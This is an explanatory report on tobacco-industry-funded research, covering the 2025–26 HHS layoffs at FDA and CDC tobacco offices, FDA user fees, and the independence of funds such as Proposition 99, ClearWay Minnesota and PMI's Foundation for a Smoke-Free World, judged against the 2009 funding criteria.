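Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued on May 5, 2025. They argued that the cuts had left HHS unable to do work the law required. On July 1, Judge Melissa DuBose of the federal court in Rhode Island issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while a case continues. The injunction covered four parts of HHS, including the tobacco center and the CDC.

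In a separate case, the Supreme Court had allowed federal layoffs to proceed, and on July 14 HHS dismissed many of the people who had received layoff notices. It spared those covered by DuBose's order, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS terminates employees after Supreme Court allows reduction in force to proceed*. By then HHS had withdrawn 113 of the tobacco center's 229 notices. Without the order, most of the other 116 people would probably have lost their jobs.

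The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Kennedy* reports that an appeals court refused in September 2025 to suspend the injunction, and that HHS dropped its appeal the next month. In March 2026 the government told DuBose that it had withdrawn all the notices at the tobacco center. It reserved the right to argue that this made the states' claims about the FDA moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

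On April 7, DuBose refused to dismiss the case. She found that the cuts had already caused tangible harm and that the states had plausibly alleged violations of the Constitution and of the law on how agencies make decisions. On July 2, the government filed a list of the documents behind the layoffs and a certification of that record (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, *Defendants' Notice*, 2026). The case was still open in late July. Georgetown Law's *New York et al v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr. et al*, which lists the main filings, shows no final ruling on whether the layoffs were legal.

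### The fees the FDA did not spend

The FDA carried $374 million from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026, partly because companies pay their fees at the end of each quarter. The FDA can't use the fees for July to September until the next fiscal year begins in October. A quarter of the fees it collected on its fiscal 2025 bills is about $174 million.

That leaves about $200 million, which is $60 million more than the seven current university centers will receive over five years.

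The FDA told Congress in its yearly report on tobacco regulation that the balance was much higher than in past years because of a mandatory "cost efficiency initiative" at HHS. The tobacco center had cut its planned spending to match the department's priorities.

The figures in the same report only partly support this explanation. The FDA collected $698.8 million in fees in fiscal 2025 and committed $663.9 million, which added only about $35 million to the balance. The other $165 million or so must have been left over from earlier years or freed up when the FDA canceled or reduced older commitments. The explanation could still be right if the center had planned to spend old savings in 2025 and the initiative stopped it, but the initiative would not then have created most of those savings.

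The FDA said it could spend the money in fiscal 2026, but its budget for that year shows no plan to do so. The tobacco items in its *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026*, including the $200 million reserved for enforcement, add up to exactly $712 million, which is one year's fees with nothing from the unspent balance. The plan dates from November 2025, and the FDA may have changed it since. The law requires the agency to report its unspent fees every year, so its report on fiscal 2026, which ended in September, should show how much is left.

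Unspent money is also a political problem for the center. An opponent of Senator Shaheen's bill to raise the fee could reasonably ask why companies should pay more when the FDA isn't using what it has.

Sequestration, which automatically withholds a percentage of federal money, can also apply to fees. In the 2026 plan, the FDA notes a 5.7% cut to the fees it charges for certifying color additives, but no cut to the tobacco fee.

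### The CDC's smoking office

The CDC's Office on Smoking and Health depended on annual appropriations from Congress rather than a fee. It used the money to support state prevention programs, telephone quitlines, and an advertising campaign called "Tips from Former Smokers". HHS eliminated the office on April 1, 2025, and Truth Initiative reported a year later that HHS had not restored it.

Congress had not cut off the office's funding. The Senate proposed $246.5 million for the office for fiscal 2026, according to ADA News' *ADA urges Congress to maintain CDC tobacco prevention funding*. Health groups asked Congress to adopt that figure and add wording to ensure the CDC used the money as intended. Congress did fund the program, with bipartisan support, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Congress Should Reject Administration's Budget Proposal to Eliminate Funding* (2026).

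But the office had no staff to spend the money. The government canceled the contract for the "Tips" campaign in November 2025, and nobody with the right expertise remained to award another, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Investment in Tobacco Control Programs* (2026). In April 2026, six health organizations wrote to Jay Bhattacharya, a senior health official, to support restoring the CDC's staff. They argued that the office needed people to use the money effectively, according to the network's *Inversión en el Control del Tabaco*.

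Truth Initiative lists some of the effects on the states:

- Georgia shut down its tobacco prevention program in May 2025.
- West Virginia lost a prevention program that teenagers ran.
- New York's tobacco control bureau lost 13 employees, and North Carolina's program lost nine.
- Some quitlines cut their counseling to a single call and stopped giving out free medication.

States stood to lose about $69 million a year for their programs and another $16 million for quitlines. They could have replaced both with little more than 1% of their fiscal 2026 settlement money, but most had long been spending the settlement money on other things.

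The office also has to defend its budget every year. The administration's proposal for fiscal 2027 would again end its funding but leave the FDA's tobacco fee unchanged. In June, the House Appropriations Committee took what the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) called a "key step" toward keeping the office funded.

### Why the FDA's staff came back

DuBose's injunction can't explain why the tobacco center recovered and the CDC's smoking office did not, because it covered both. The fee seems at first to explain the difference. The injunction stopped HHS from dismissing people but did not by itself put them back to work. CBS News reported that in June 2025, when a California court was blocking the layoffs, Kennedy told a House committee that the affected staff would stay on leave until that court's injunction ended. At the end of September, 97 of the tobacco center's employees were still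 on paid leave awaiting dismissal, so the companies' fees were paying people whom HHS would not let work.

But other offices without a fee also recovered. In January 2026 HHS withdrew all the remaining layoff notices at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a part of the CDC that studies workplace hazards and relies mainly on appropriations. It also withdrew the last seven notices at a small statistical office whose work includes updating the federal poverty guidelines.

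The kind of work each office did probably mattered more than where its money came from. Tobacco companies need the FDA to approve their new products and want it to act against illegal competitors. The first notices HHS withdrew at the center included those sent to staff who handled inspections, fines and fees. Companies don't need the CDC smoking office's permission to sell anything, so those it helped, mainly smokers and state health departments, had less power to demand its return.

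The fee did help, because it left HHS without a budget reason for the cuts and the law let the FDA keep unspent fees, whereas a yearly appropriation usually expires. The injunction gave HHS time to reverse itself before it had dismissed everyone. A levy meant to survive a hostile administration would need similar protection for the people who spend the money, which is easier to provide if they work for a separate organization, as the foundation's staff do.

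### What happened to the research

The cuts did not end the two main research programs, the university centers and the PATH study. It is harder to tell whether smaller projects lost money. The FDA's report puts product review, research and research infrastructure in a single category, which received $293.3 million in fiscal 2025. It does not list individual grants, so readers can't use it to check whether the agency ended or redirected any, or why. Other NIH tobacco grants use ordinary appropriations, so losing one would not affect the fee money.

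The layoffs removed people whom the research depends on. The last group to return, in February 2026, included 13 who handled the center's purchases and awards, many of whom managed its grants, contracts and agreements with other agencies. The university centers may have noticed little, because NIH administers their grants, but new work that needed a contract or a transfer of money from the FDA could easily have stalled. Officials can also steer research without canceling anything, because the FDA helps choose the topics.

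Losing the CDC's office also put shared research at risk. The office and the FDA together ran the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a main source of figures on teenage vaping. When Senator Ron Wyden attacked the administration's vaping policy in August 2026, he took his youth figures from Altria's analysis of the 2025 survey. He didn't explain why he used a tobacco company's analysis, but he may have had no official one to cite.

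### Donations and flavored e-cigarettes

Tobacco companies can't choose the research their fees fund, but they can lobby the officials who control the FDA. *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (Tahir, 2026) reports that tobacco interests gave $6 million in 2025 to Trump's inauguration and to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. Trump also owned shares in Altria and as much as $1.64 million of stock in Philip Morris International, which is now separate from Altria.

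Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee (2026), used press reports to reconstruct what happened the next spring:

- April 30, 2026: Reynolds American, the parent of R.J. Reynolds, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, more than half of what the committee raised that month.
- May 2: The company's top lawyer and two lobbyists had lunch with Trump and complained about the FDA's rules on flavored e-cigarettes. Trump telephoned Kennedy, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and the head of Medicare and Medicaid.
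- May 8: The FDA announced that it would stop giving priority to action against many flavored e-cigarettes whose makers had applied for approval but not received it.
- May 12: Makary, who had argued against approving flavored e-cigarettes, resigned.

Wyden called this a quid pro quo. Six senators had already written to Reynolds and Altria in June to ask about their donations and meetings, describing the new policy as a "lucrative payday" (Rumney, 2026, *US senators question Big Tobacco on lobbying related to FDA policy shift*). Neither Reynolds nor the White House immediately responded to the news agency's questions.

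The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the donation bought the policy. The administration had already set up a faster review for nicotine pouches, and Trump had boasted of having "saved" flavored vapes. The companies had also complained for years that the FDA's slow approvals left the market to illegal devices, mostly from China. Reynolds valued that illegal trade at about $9.4 billion. Altria told Reuters that the new policy would help by combining enforcement with a larger legal market.

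The FDA's record for fiscal 2025 partly supports the administration's claim to be tough on illegal products. The agency refused entry to more than 9,000 tobacco products, up from 1,600 the year before, and two large seizures took in over 6.5 million unauthorized e-cigarettes. It also halved its backlog of applications for new products, mostly by denying them. It denied about 187,000 e-cigarette applications and authorized five. But action against illegal imports also helps the large US companies, whose products compete with those imports.

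The May decision was not based on any new finding that flavored e-cigarettes were safe for teenagers. Wyden quoted a June memo on one brand in which the FDA still said that limits on advertising and sales "cannot mitigate the substantial risk to youth". The FDA also said companies had not shown that fruit flavors were better than tobacco flavor at getting smokers to switch. Some fee-funded research, such as the Vermont trials, somewhat supports allowing more flavored e-cigarettes, but the FDA's own reviewers had not reached that conclusion.

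In November 2026 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids asked Congress to investigate the industry's influence on the administration. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had ordered tens of millions of dollars' worth of Geek Bar e-cigarettes released into the country. If the report is right, the White House overrode the kind of enforcement for which the FDA had set aside $200 million in fees that year.

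## Other tobacco-funded research bodies and a test of their independence

In 2025 the main threat to fee-funded tobacco research came from politicians and had little to do with the companies that pay the fee. Knowing who pays is therefore not enough to judge whether a research fund is independent. Tobacco researchers began working on a fuller test in 2003, at the workshop for which Joanna Cohen wrote her paper on grantees who take tobacco money. In 2007 about 30 researchers, advocates and funders met in Austin, Texas, to look for a way to use the industry's money that their field could accept. Some of them took tobacco grants, while others thought nobody in tobacco control should.

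They agreed that they needed shared criteria. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, proposed eight in 2009:

1. **Transparency and independence.** The funder publishes its deadlines, reviewers and scoring rules, and no reviewer works for the tobacco industry.
2. **Competition.** Applicants compete, and experts judge them on scientific grounds. Poor science wastes money and is easier for a company to misuse.
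3. **Data and publication.** Researchers own their data and can publish whatever they find.
4. **Research agenda.** Neither the industry nor anyone else with a stake in the results chooses the questions.
5. **Governance.** An independent board runs the fund without needing the sponsor's approval.
6. **Conflicts of interest.** A written policy covers applicants and reviewers, and someone enforces it. It prohibits some ties outright, such as owning shares in a company whose product the study tests.
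7. **Publicity.** The industry gains as little good publicity as possible at the expense of public health.
8. **Feasibility.** Someone could realistically set the fund up.

The Council for Tobacco Research failed mainly on the fourth. Cohen and colleagues warn that even money with "no strings attached" can influence what researchers study, because they may feel obliged to the funder or hope for another grant.

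### What the criteria favored

Cohen and colleagues applied the criteria to the four funding models that *Tobacco in Australia* later summarized. They thought a dedicated tax or license fee could score very highly on every criterion except feasibility, though legislators might compromise by giving the industry a seat on a review panel. Payments under a court order or settlement could do about as well, but would probably be temporary, and such lawsuits are not easy to bring in most countries' legal systems.

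Voluntary contributions through an independent third party ranked in the middle. A well-designed organization could meet the criteria for fair grants and freedom to publish, but the companies would gain some publicity and could stop paying if they disliked the results. No tobacco company had yet funded a truly independent body of this kind. Direct grants to universities were the least acceptable option, though the easiest to arrange.

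The best example of a third party is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency. Its sponsors can comment on its draft research plan, but its research committee makes the final decisions. The sponsors normally commit money for five years at a time. One of the paper's authors worked there, so the praise was not entirely impartial. The Institute also had government money and a regulator behind it, and a tobacco version could not have counted on either at the time.

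Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act the same year, making a version of the least feasible model national law. Mitch Zeller, the paper's second author, later ran the FDA's tobacco center. Another author, Thomas Eissenberg, later did research funded by that center. He had argued that tobacco companies should pay for studies of their own products, because otherwise the public would be subsidizing them.

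The paper viewed taxes and court-ordered payments favorably, but it assumed that someone would set them up well and maintain them. Three funds that already existed in 2009 can be used to test that assumption.

### California's tobacco tax

In 1988, California voters approved Proposition 99, a tax of 25 cents on each pack of cigarettes. It reserved 5% of the revenue for research, or $12.5 million for every billion packs sold. The University of California used this money to create the Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, which awards grants to researchers in the state after competitive peer review. Tobacco companies have no say in the awards. Because the tax is a fixed amount per pack, the program's income falls as people smoke less. In 2016, voters added another $2 a pack and gave the program a share of the new revenue.

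Cohen and colleagues describe California as having used this model successfully for many years, and they credit legislation with "a degree of permanency". But during the program's first decade, in 1994 and 1995, the legislature diverted money from the research and health education accounts to medical care for people with low incomes. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, an advocacy group, sued the state.

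The legislature could amend Proposition 99 only by a four-fifths vote, and only in ways consistent with its purposes. A state appeals court ruled in December 1996 that the diversion was inconsistent with those purposes. The legislature had the four-fifths vote it needed, so the supermajority rule alone would not have prevented the diversion.

The diversion was easy to defend politically because medical care for poor people was a worthy use of the money. Many other states also diverted their settlement money, but advocates there had no earmark to enforce. California's law guaranteed researchers a percentage, and an outside group was willing to sue over it.

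A court can more easily protect a research budget than the researchers who depend on it. According to Landman and Glantz, the tobacco industry has also tried to get individual researchers' funding cut by working through friendly elected officials and front groups. Stanton Glantz, who worked at the University of California, was one of the targets, so this is partly his own account.

### Minnesota and the flight attendants

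Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in May 1998, near the end of a trial and six months before the Master Settlement Agreement. Its settlement led to a nonprofit, later called ClearWay Minnesota, with $202 million, about 3% of what the state won, to fund research and help smokers quit. The legislature could spend the rest of the settlement on other things, but it could not redirect this money because a separate organization held it.

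Supervision by a state court exposed ClearWay to a different kind of pressure. In 2002 Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, complained to the court that the organization was neglecting individual smokers in favor of campaigns for local smoke-free laws, and that it gave grants to groups with ties to its own directors. ClearWay survived, but had to put more into services for people trying to quit. Whatever Hatch's motives were, the complaint about grants would have been worth investigating, because people who know enough about tobacco to run such a fund often work for organizations that want its money.

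ClearWay was meant to last at most 25 years and closed a little early, around the end of 2021. The American Legacy Foundation saved money in the hope of lasting indefinitely.

The Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute came from a lawsuit that nonsmoking flight attendants brought against the cigarette companies over illnesses they blamed on smoke in aircraft cabins. In October 1997, during the trial in Miami, the companies agreed to pay $300 million for the institute. The Master Settlement Agreement later scheduled the same amount for a single year of the foundation's education fund. The attendants received no damages under the settlement but could still sue individually.

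The institute's grants supported research on diseases linked to secondhand smoke, including centers at Johns Hopkins and the University of California, San Francisco. The companies had no control over the grants, but flight attendants sat on the board while other attendants were still suing, and research linking secondhand smoke to disease could help those lawsuits. The fourth criterion covers anyone with a stake in the results, so it applies to the attendants too, although their stake was well known and tiny compared with the companies'.

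Some attendants later challenged how the institute was using the money. A dispute over whether their lawyers had a conflict of interest reached the Florida Supreme Court in 2014. The single endowment had protected the institute from legislatures and falling cigarette sales, but it did not prevent disagreement among the people the institute was created for.

### Philip Morris International tries the voluntary route

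In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, announced that it would fund a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World ("Smoke-Free World"). Its founding president was Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official. PMI pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total. The yearly amount was about 0.1% of PMI's annual revenue and half the estimated cost of its sponsorship deal with Ferrari, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

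The American bans on reviving the industry's old research bodies did not stop PMI. According to BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021), PMI's parent company had been a party to the US litigation, but PMI itself had not, for technical reasons.

Yach said the new body's founding documents met the 2009 criteria. Smoke-Free World promised an independent agenda, freedom to publish and protection against conflicts of interest. According to its World Economic Forum profile, *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, its bylaws kept the industry from influencing how it spent its money. Cohen herself disagreed that it met the criteria.

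The most detailed check was by van der Eijk, Bero and Malone, in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, who read the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and the pledge agreement in mid-2018. Lisa Bero had also co-written the 1996 study of the Center for Indoor Air Research. They found several weaknesses:

- The certificate committed Smoke-Free World to promoting "tobacco harm reduction". PMI sold heated tobacco and other alternatives to cigarettes, and its payments depended on Smoke-Free World working toward its stated purposes.
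- Yach had planned the organization privately with PMI and then chose its first directors. Of the six directors in July 2018, two had worked for PepsiCo, his former employer.
- The conflict-of-interest policy covered financial ties only, and a majority of the board could waive a conflict.
- A director chaired the science committee, and the board could remove any committee member without giving a reason.
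- The bylaws promised to judge grants by established scientific criteria, but Smoke-Free World had not published them.

The first weakness matters most because a company that writes a research fund's purpose has already made the most important decision about its agenda and does not need to interfere again. The topic itself was defensible, since the FDA has used fee money to test whether e-cigarettes help smokers. But the FDA does not sell e-cigarettes, and the companies that pay its fee cannot withhold their money if the answer is no.

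### The dispute over its independence

Health organizations mostly refused to deal with Smoke-Free World. The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said in January 2018 that their schools would not work with it, according to *Heated tobacco products*. When Smoke-Free World proposed working with the WHO a year later, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, turned it down and urged governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reported.

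Yach replied that the governing documents had "fully insulated" the organization from the industry. Asked about a conflict of interest, he said he saw "a confluence of interest" with PMI in reducing the harm from tobacco. He may have been partly right, because PMI wanted smokers to switch to its newer products. But it was still promoting cigarettes, so it had much less interest in smokers quitting nicotine altogether.

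The boycott made the organization harder to fix. Marian Jacobs, a director with medical expertise, resigned after what the board's minutes called "pressure and personal attacks from critics". Van der Eijk and colleagues criticized the board's lack of tobacco expertise, while acknowledging that the hostile reception may have made experts hard to recruit. But a different board could not have changed who wrote the organization's purposes or who could stop its funding.

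Smoke-Free World's spending gave critics better evidence than its bylaws did. In 2019, almost a third of its $80 million budget went on salaries, public relations and legal fees, according to BMJ. Only about one in six grantees on that year's tax return appeared to be at academic institutions. A contract with the public relations firm Ogilvy grew from about $543,000 to more than $5 million in 2018.

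*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) covers the Foundation's work from 2017 to 2021 and reports marked similarities to earlier corporate efforts to shape science. The Foundation also had trouble getting its work published. One journal withdrew a planned special issue after learning of the tobacco money. Another journal's publisher attached a warning about the editorial process to every article in a special issue whose editor and guest editor both had links to the Foundation's grants.

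A former employee sued Smoke-Free World in January 2021, alleging that it worked to increase the industry's profits and promoted youth vaping. The two sides settled that June, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Many of these criticisms have a common source. Anna Gilmore co-wrote the BMJ article and the 2023 study, and she leads the research group behind Tobacco Tactics. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against tobacco, has given money for much of the group's work. However, the spending figures come from tax returns, which anyone can check.

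### How PMI cut the money

PMI did not keep to the original pledge. After two years at $80 million, it paid $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022. The 2022 payment was the minimum under the pledge then in force, which allowed for up to $35 million.

In 2023 PMI paid another $17.5 million and then ended the agreement with a final grant of $122.5 million, equal to seven more years of minimum payments. It contributed $407 million from 2017 to 2023, or 42% of the sum it had announced.

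The cuts may not have been a punishment. The agreement tied the payments partly to what Smoke-Free World needed, and it may have needed less than planned. But Cohen and colleagues had suggested a fixed term as protection against a sponsor's displeasure, and the 12-year term gave very little protection here, because the two parties could rewrite the pledge by agreement and Smoke-Free World had no other large donor.

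Under the original agreement, Smoke-Free World was to be free from PMI's direct or indirect "influence". Under the September 2020 version, which also lowered the payments, it was to be free only from "improper influence", and the two could exchange information. There is no evidence that PMI offered money in return for the new wording, but an organization that depends on one donor is in a weak position to refuse such a change.

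The participating manufacturers could sue the American Legacy Foundation, but they could not pay it less because they disliked an advertisement.

### A new name and an endowment

Cliff Douglas, a former vice president for tobacco control at the American Cancer Society, became the organization's president around the time of the final payment. According to Asian Trader, Douglas said the organization would take no more money from the nicotine industry and would look for other donors. In May 2024 the organization became Global Action to End Smoking ("Global Action").

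In February 2024, during this change, three of the people who wrote the 2009 criteria applied them again, to the organization, in *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024). They concluded that they could not yet assess it thoroughly because it had not announced critical details of its governance and decision-making. They asked it to address each criterion publicly.

This verdict was more open than the one Cohen and Eissenberg had given in 2021, when they and their co-authors called for researchers to reject any relationship with the organization. It was reasonable, since PMI had given up its power to withhold future payments. But the organization had claimed from the beginning to meet the criteria, so it could have been expected to have the details ready.

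Some of the missing information has since appeared, and it is mixed. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, the new policy against tobacco money is not in the bylaws, which would still allow such funding. A 2024 conflict-of-interest policy requires people to disclose a stake in a tobacco or nicotine company only if it is 5% or more. A 1% stake in a major tobacco company could be worth over a billion dollars, so hardly anyone would have to disclose a stake in one.

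STOP's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) counts 47 grants, worth $19.5 million, that the renamed organization made in 2024. Many went to recipients it had also funded when its money came from PMI. One research center in Italy has received $18.4 million since 2018. The five new grantees were all to work on harm reduction or "reduced-risk" products.

STOP, a watchdog group that Bloomberg Philanthropies funds, also objects that Global Action is "still running on cigarette money". The same was true of the flight attendants' institute and ClearWay Minnesota. The origin of the money matters less than whether it still gives the company leverage, and PMI has much less leverage over an organization it has finished paying. The stronger objection is that Global Action kept the agenda and many of the grantees that PMI's money had put in place. It might also want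 PMI's money again one day.

Global Action had found no large new donor by the end of 2025, and its assets had fallen by $13.9 million in a year, to $115.4 million. At that rate they would last about eight years. Douglas left in June 2025 as part of a restructuring. The WHO still refuses to work with the organization.

### Scoring the funds

Cohen and colleagues grouped some of the criteria together when they applied them. Judged in the same groups, the compelled funds and PMI's voluntary one compare roughly as follows:

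| Fund | Fair grants and freedom to publish | Agenda and governance | Conflicts of interest | Avoiding good publicity for the industry | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's research program | Good: competitive peer review | Mixed: no industry role, but legislators diverted money | Mixed: the university running it also took Philip Morris grants | Good: companies get no credit for a tax | Low: needed a statewide vote |
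| ClearWay Minnesota | Good: funded outside research | Mixed: no industry role, but the court could redirect spending | Mixed: complaints about grants to directors' associates | Good: paid under a settlement | Low: needed a long lawsuit |
| Flight attendants' institute | Good: funded university research centers | Mixed: no industry role, but a narrow subject | Mixed: some attendants had lawsuits that the research could help | Good: paid under a settlement | Low: needed a class action |
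| American Legacy Foundation | Mixed: helped evaluate its own campaign | Mixed: no industry directors, but the settlement restricted its spending | Mixed: strict for grantees, no rule for directors in the settlement | Good: its ads criticized the companies | Low: needed lawsuits by most states |
| Federal research centers | Good: NIH peer review, and researchers own their data | Mixed: no industry role, but the FDA helps choose topics | Mixed: researchers depend on the regulator they study | Good: a fee required by law | Low: needed an act of Congress |
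| Smoke-Free World, to 2023 | Poor: criteria unpublished in 2018, many grants for advocacy | Poor: tied to purposes agreed with PMI | Poor: the board could waive conflicts | Poor: PMI could present itself as helping to end smoking | High: one company could start it |
| Global Action, since 2024 | Unclear: many of the same grantees | Mixed: PMI has stopped paying, but its influence on the agenda remains | Poor: 5% disclosure threshold | Mixed: PMI can still point to its past gifts | High: already had the money |

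Compulsion helps most by denying the payer good publicity and the power to withhold its money, and makes much less difference to the quality of the grants. A voluntary funder can use open competition and let researchers publish freely, as the Health Effects Institute does, though many do not. According to *New image, same tactics*, a review found that research sponsored by the e-cigarette maker JUUL failed seven of eight criteria for industry-supported research. But a legislature that creates a levy still has to write the rules on peer review, data and conflicts of interest. Braun and colleagues suggest that the best control on corporate influence may be for an independent body to administer the industry's payments, which would be useful whether or not the payments were compulsory.

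Compulsion can even add a new source of pressure. All five compelled funds needed a legislature, a court or a regulator to create or run them, and most later had trouble with one. The eight 2009 criteria cover who sets the agenda and who governs, but not who can cut off or divert the money. Until the court ruled in 1996, California's program was more exposed to losing its money than its otherwise good scores suggest. The flight attendants' institute was among the safest because its $300 million came from a single settlement.

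## Whether companies can be made to pay before harm is proved

All five compelled tobacco funds took money from an industry whose product scientists had already shown to be deadly. Studies linking cigarettes to cancer had reached the public by 1954, but the foundation's first settlement payments did not come until 1999. By then someone had leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers, more than 40 states had sued, and the companies feared losing. This history suggests an argument against trying to impose a levy on another industry before harm is proved. If it took all that to make cigarette makers pay, an industry with money and lobbyists will presumably block any levy until plaintiffs can prove the harm it caused.

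Few people seem to defend the argument in this full form. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Need a Truth Campaign for the AI Era* comes fairly close, because it proposes that state attorneys general put part of any settlements from their current technology lawsuits into a fund for independent watchdogs, media literacy and worker education, after victims have received their share. But it presents the lawsuits as a rare opportunity rather than a requirement, and says that ideally governments would pay for the education directly.

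The argument combines two kinds of proof: scientific evidence that a product does harm, and proof in court that a company broke the law. Tobacco is a good test of whether a levy needs proof in court but a poor test of whether it needs scientific evidence, because every tobacco levy came after the science was strong. California's voters, for example, approved a cigarette tax that funded research in 1988, six years before the first state lawsuit but 24 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.

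There is also a weaker claim, that lawsuits are unnecessary but make companies pay more. This one is partly right.

### The Supreme Court's 2000 ruling

When the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, it argued that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*.

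The majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country. But if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, the law would have required it to ban them, because it could not find them safe. Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA that authority.

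The agency therefore had overwhelming evidence of harm but no power to act on it until Congress passed a new law nine years later.

### Fraud without funding

The government won its federal racketeering case against the tobacco companies, but the companies still did not have to fund research or public education. That result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that companies pay once someone proves their guilt.

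The government originally asked for much more, about $280 billion that the companies had made through fraud, according to the Department of Justice's 2010 petition to the Supreme Court, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. The racketeering law lets a judge issue orders to "prevent and restrain" violations. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that this covers only forward-looking remedies. That excluded taking away past profits, so the government lost its claim to the $280 billion before the trial had finished.

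The government then looked for payments that it could describe as forward-looking. It asked for $130 billion over 25 years to help smokers quit, and later cut its total demand to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The details are in the Department of Justice's *United States' Notice of Filing Proposed Final Judgment and Order* (2005):

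- The companies would pay $500 million a quarter for five years, or $10 billion, for a national program to help people quit. It would offer free counseling and medication to at least 2.5 million smokers a year. If money allowed, the program could also fund research into new treatments.
- They would pay the American Legacy Foundation $100 million a quarter for ten years, or $4 billion. This was more than twice what the settlement had scheduled for it.
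- Each manufacturer would have to reduce the share of people aged 12 to 20 who smoked its brands, by 6% by the end of 2007 and 42% by the end of 2013. A company that missed its target would at first pay $3,000 for each young smoker above it, so a miss of 100,000 people would cost $300 million.

The proposal also corrected some of the settlement's mistakes. The companies would be jointly liable for the main payments, so if one failed to pay, the others would have to cover its share. The payments would not depend on market share. The foundation could save part of the money, and no company could sue it for breaking the terms of the settlement or the court's order. The government filed the proposal in June 2005, when the foundation was still waiting for a ruling in its dispute with Lorillard.

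Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had committed fraud for decades and were likely to continue. She wrote that the programs to help smokers quit and to educate the public would "unquestionably serve the public interest". But she refused to order either, because the 2005 ruling did not allow it. She could still make the companies publish corrective statements and stop calling cigarettes "light", since those orders were meant to prevent new deception.

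The government argued that addiction made the old fraud a continuing problem, since a smoker whom the companies deceived in 1985 might still be buying cigarettes in 2010 because of it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2009, saying that the programs addressed "future effects of past RICO violations, not future RICO violations" (RICO is the racketeering law).

In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice pointed out that two other appeals courts had allowed judges to take away illegal profits under the same law, at least in some circumstances. It also argued that "restrain" can mean to limit something's effects. This was a reasonable reading, and one of the three appeals judges had largely agreed with the government in 2005. But the Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

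So the result depended on the wording of one statute. Under a law that allowed broader remedies, a court might have ordered the companies to pay $14 billion on the same evidence. The 1998 settlement avoided this problem because the companies agreed to it, and a settlement can include terms that a court might have no power to order.

### The 2009 fee and the size of the payments

Congress did not need a verdict to impose the FDA's tobacco fee. The fee applies both to companies that took part in the fraud and to ones that did not exist at the time, because each pays according to its current sales. Philip Morris supported the law, although its main rivals opposed it.

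Lawsuits probably still helped, though their role was weaker than the argument implies. They had made public millions of pages of documents that destroyed the companies' credibility, which must have made it easier for Congress to act.

Over its first 25 years the settlement was worth more than $8 billion a year, roughly 12 times what the FDA fee brings in. This seems to support the claim that lawsuits raise the sum companies pay, but the states were claiming for the damage smoking had done, which was far more than it costs to run a regulator.

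The lawsuits got far more money out of the companies than Congress did, but Congress reserved more for work on tobacco. The settlement scheduled at most $325 million for the foundation in any one year. Congress reserved more than twice that amount each year for the FDA's tobacco work, with no end date. The states kept nearly all of the lawsuit money for other uses.

### Levies on industries that had not lost in court

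Other industries are a better test of whether a levy has to wait for scientific evidence of harm. Since 2003, Italian law has required drug companies to pay 5% of their spending on promotion to doctors, excluding staff costs. Part of the money funds independent trials, including comparisons between drugs that the makers have little reason to test against each other.

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 put a fee on health insurers, and on employers that insure their own workers, to help pay for research comparing treatments. It began at $1 a year for each person covered, rose to $2, and has since increased with health spending. In 2019 Congress extended the fee for ten years.

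Britain's gambling levy began in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with 20% for research and the rest for treatment and prevention.

American farmers have paid levies of this kind for much longer, mostly to advertise their products. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Farm Promotion ("Check-Off") Programs* (2008) lists 18 national programs, which together collected roughly $780 million a year. Dairy farmers paid $281.2 million and popcorn processors $600,000. The usual reason for making the levies compulsory is that a farmer who refused to contribute would still benefit from advertisements that others paid for.

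No law requires carmakers to fund the Health Effects Institute, but regulation gave them a reason to. They set it up with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and the two sides share its core costs equally. Congress had tightened the rules in 1977 and forbidden emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so the companies needed research that the EPA would trust.

These arrangements began with very different levels of agreement about harm:

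| Arrangement | What people already accepted | Who consented |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's charge on drug promotion | Drug makers produced much of the evidence that doctors used, but the drugs were legal and generally useful | Legislators |
| US fee on health insurance | Doctors lacked good comparisons of treatments; nobody had to show that insurers caused harm | Congress, in 2010 and again in 2019 |
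| Britain's gambling levy | Gambling can be addictive and ruinous | Parliament, after years in which companies had donated voluntarily |
| US beef levy | No harm | Congress, and then a large majority of the producers who voted |
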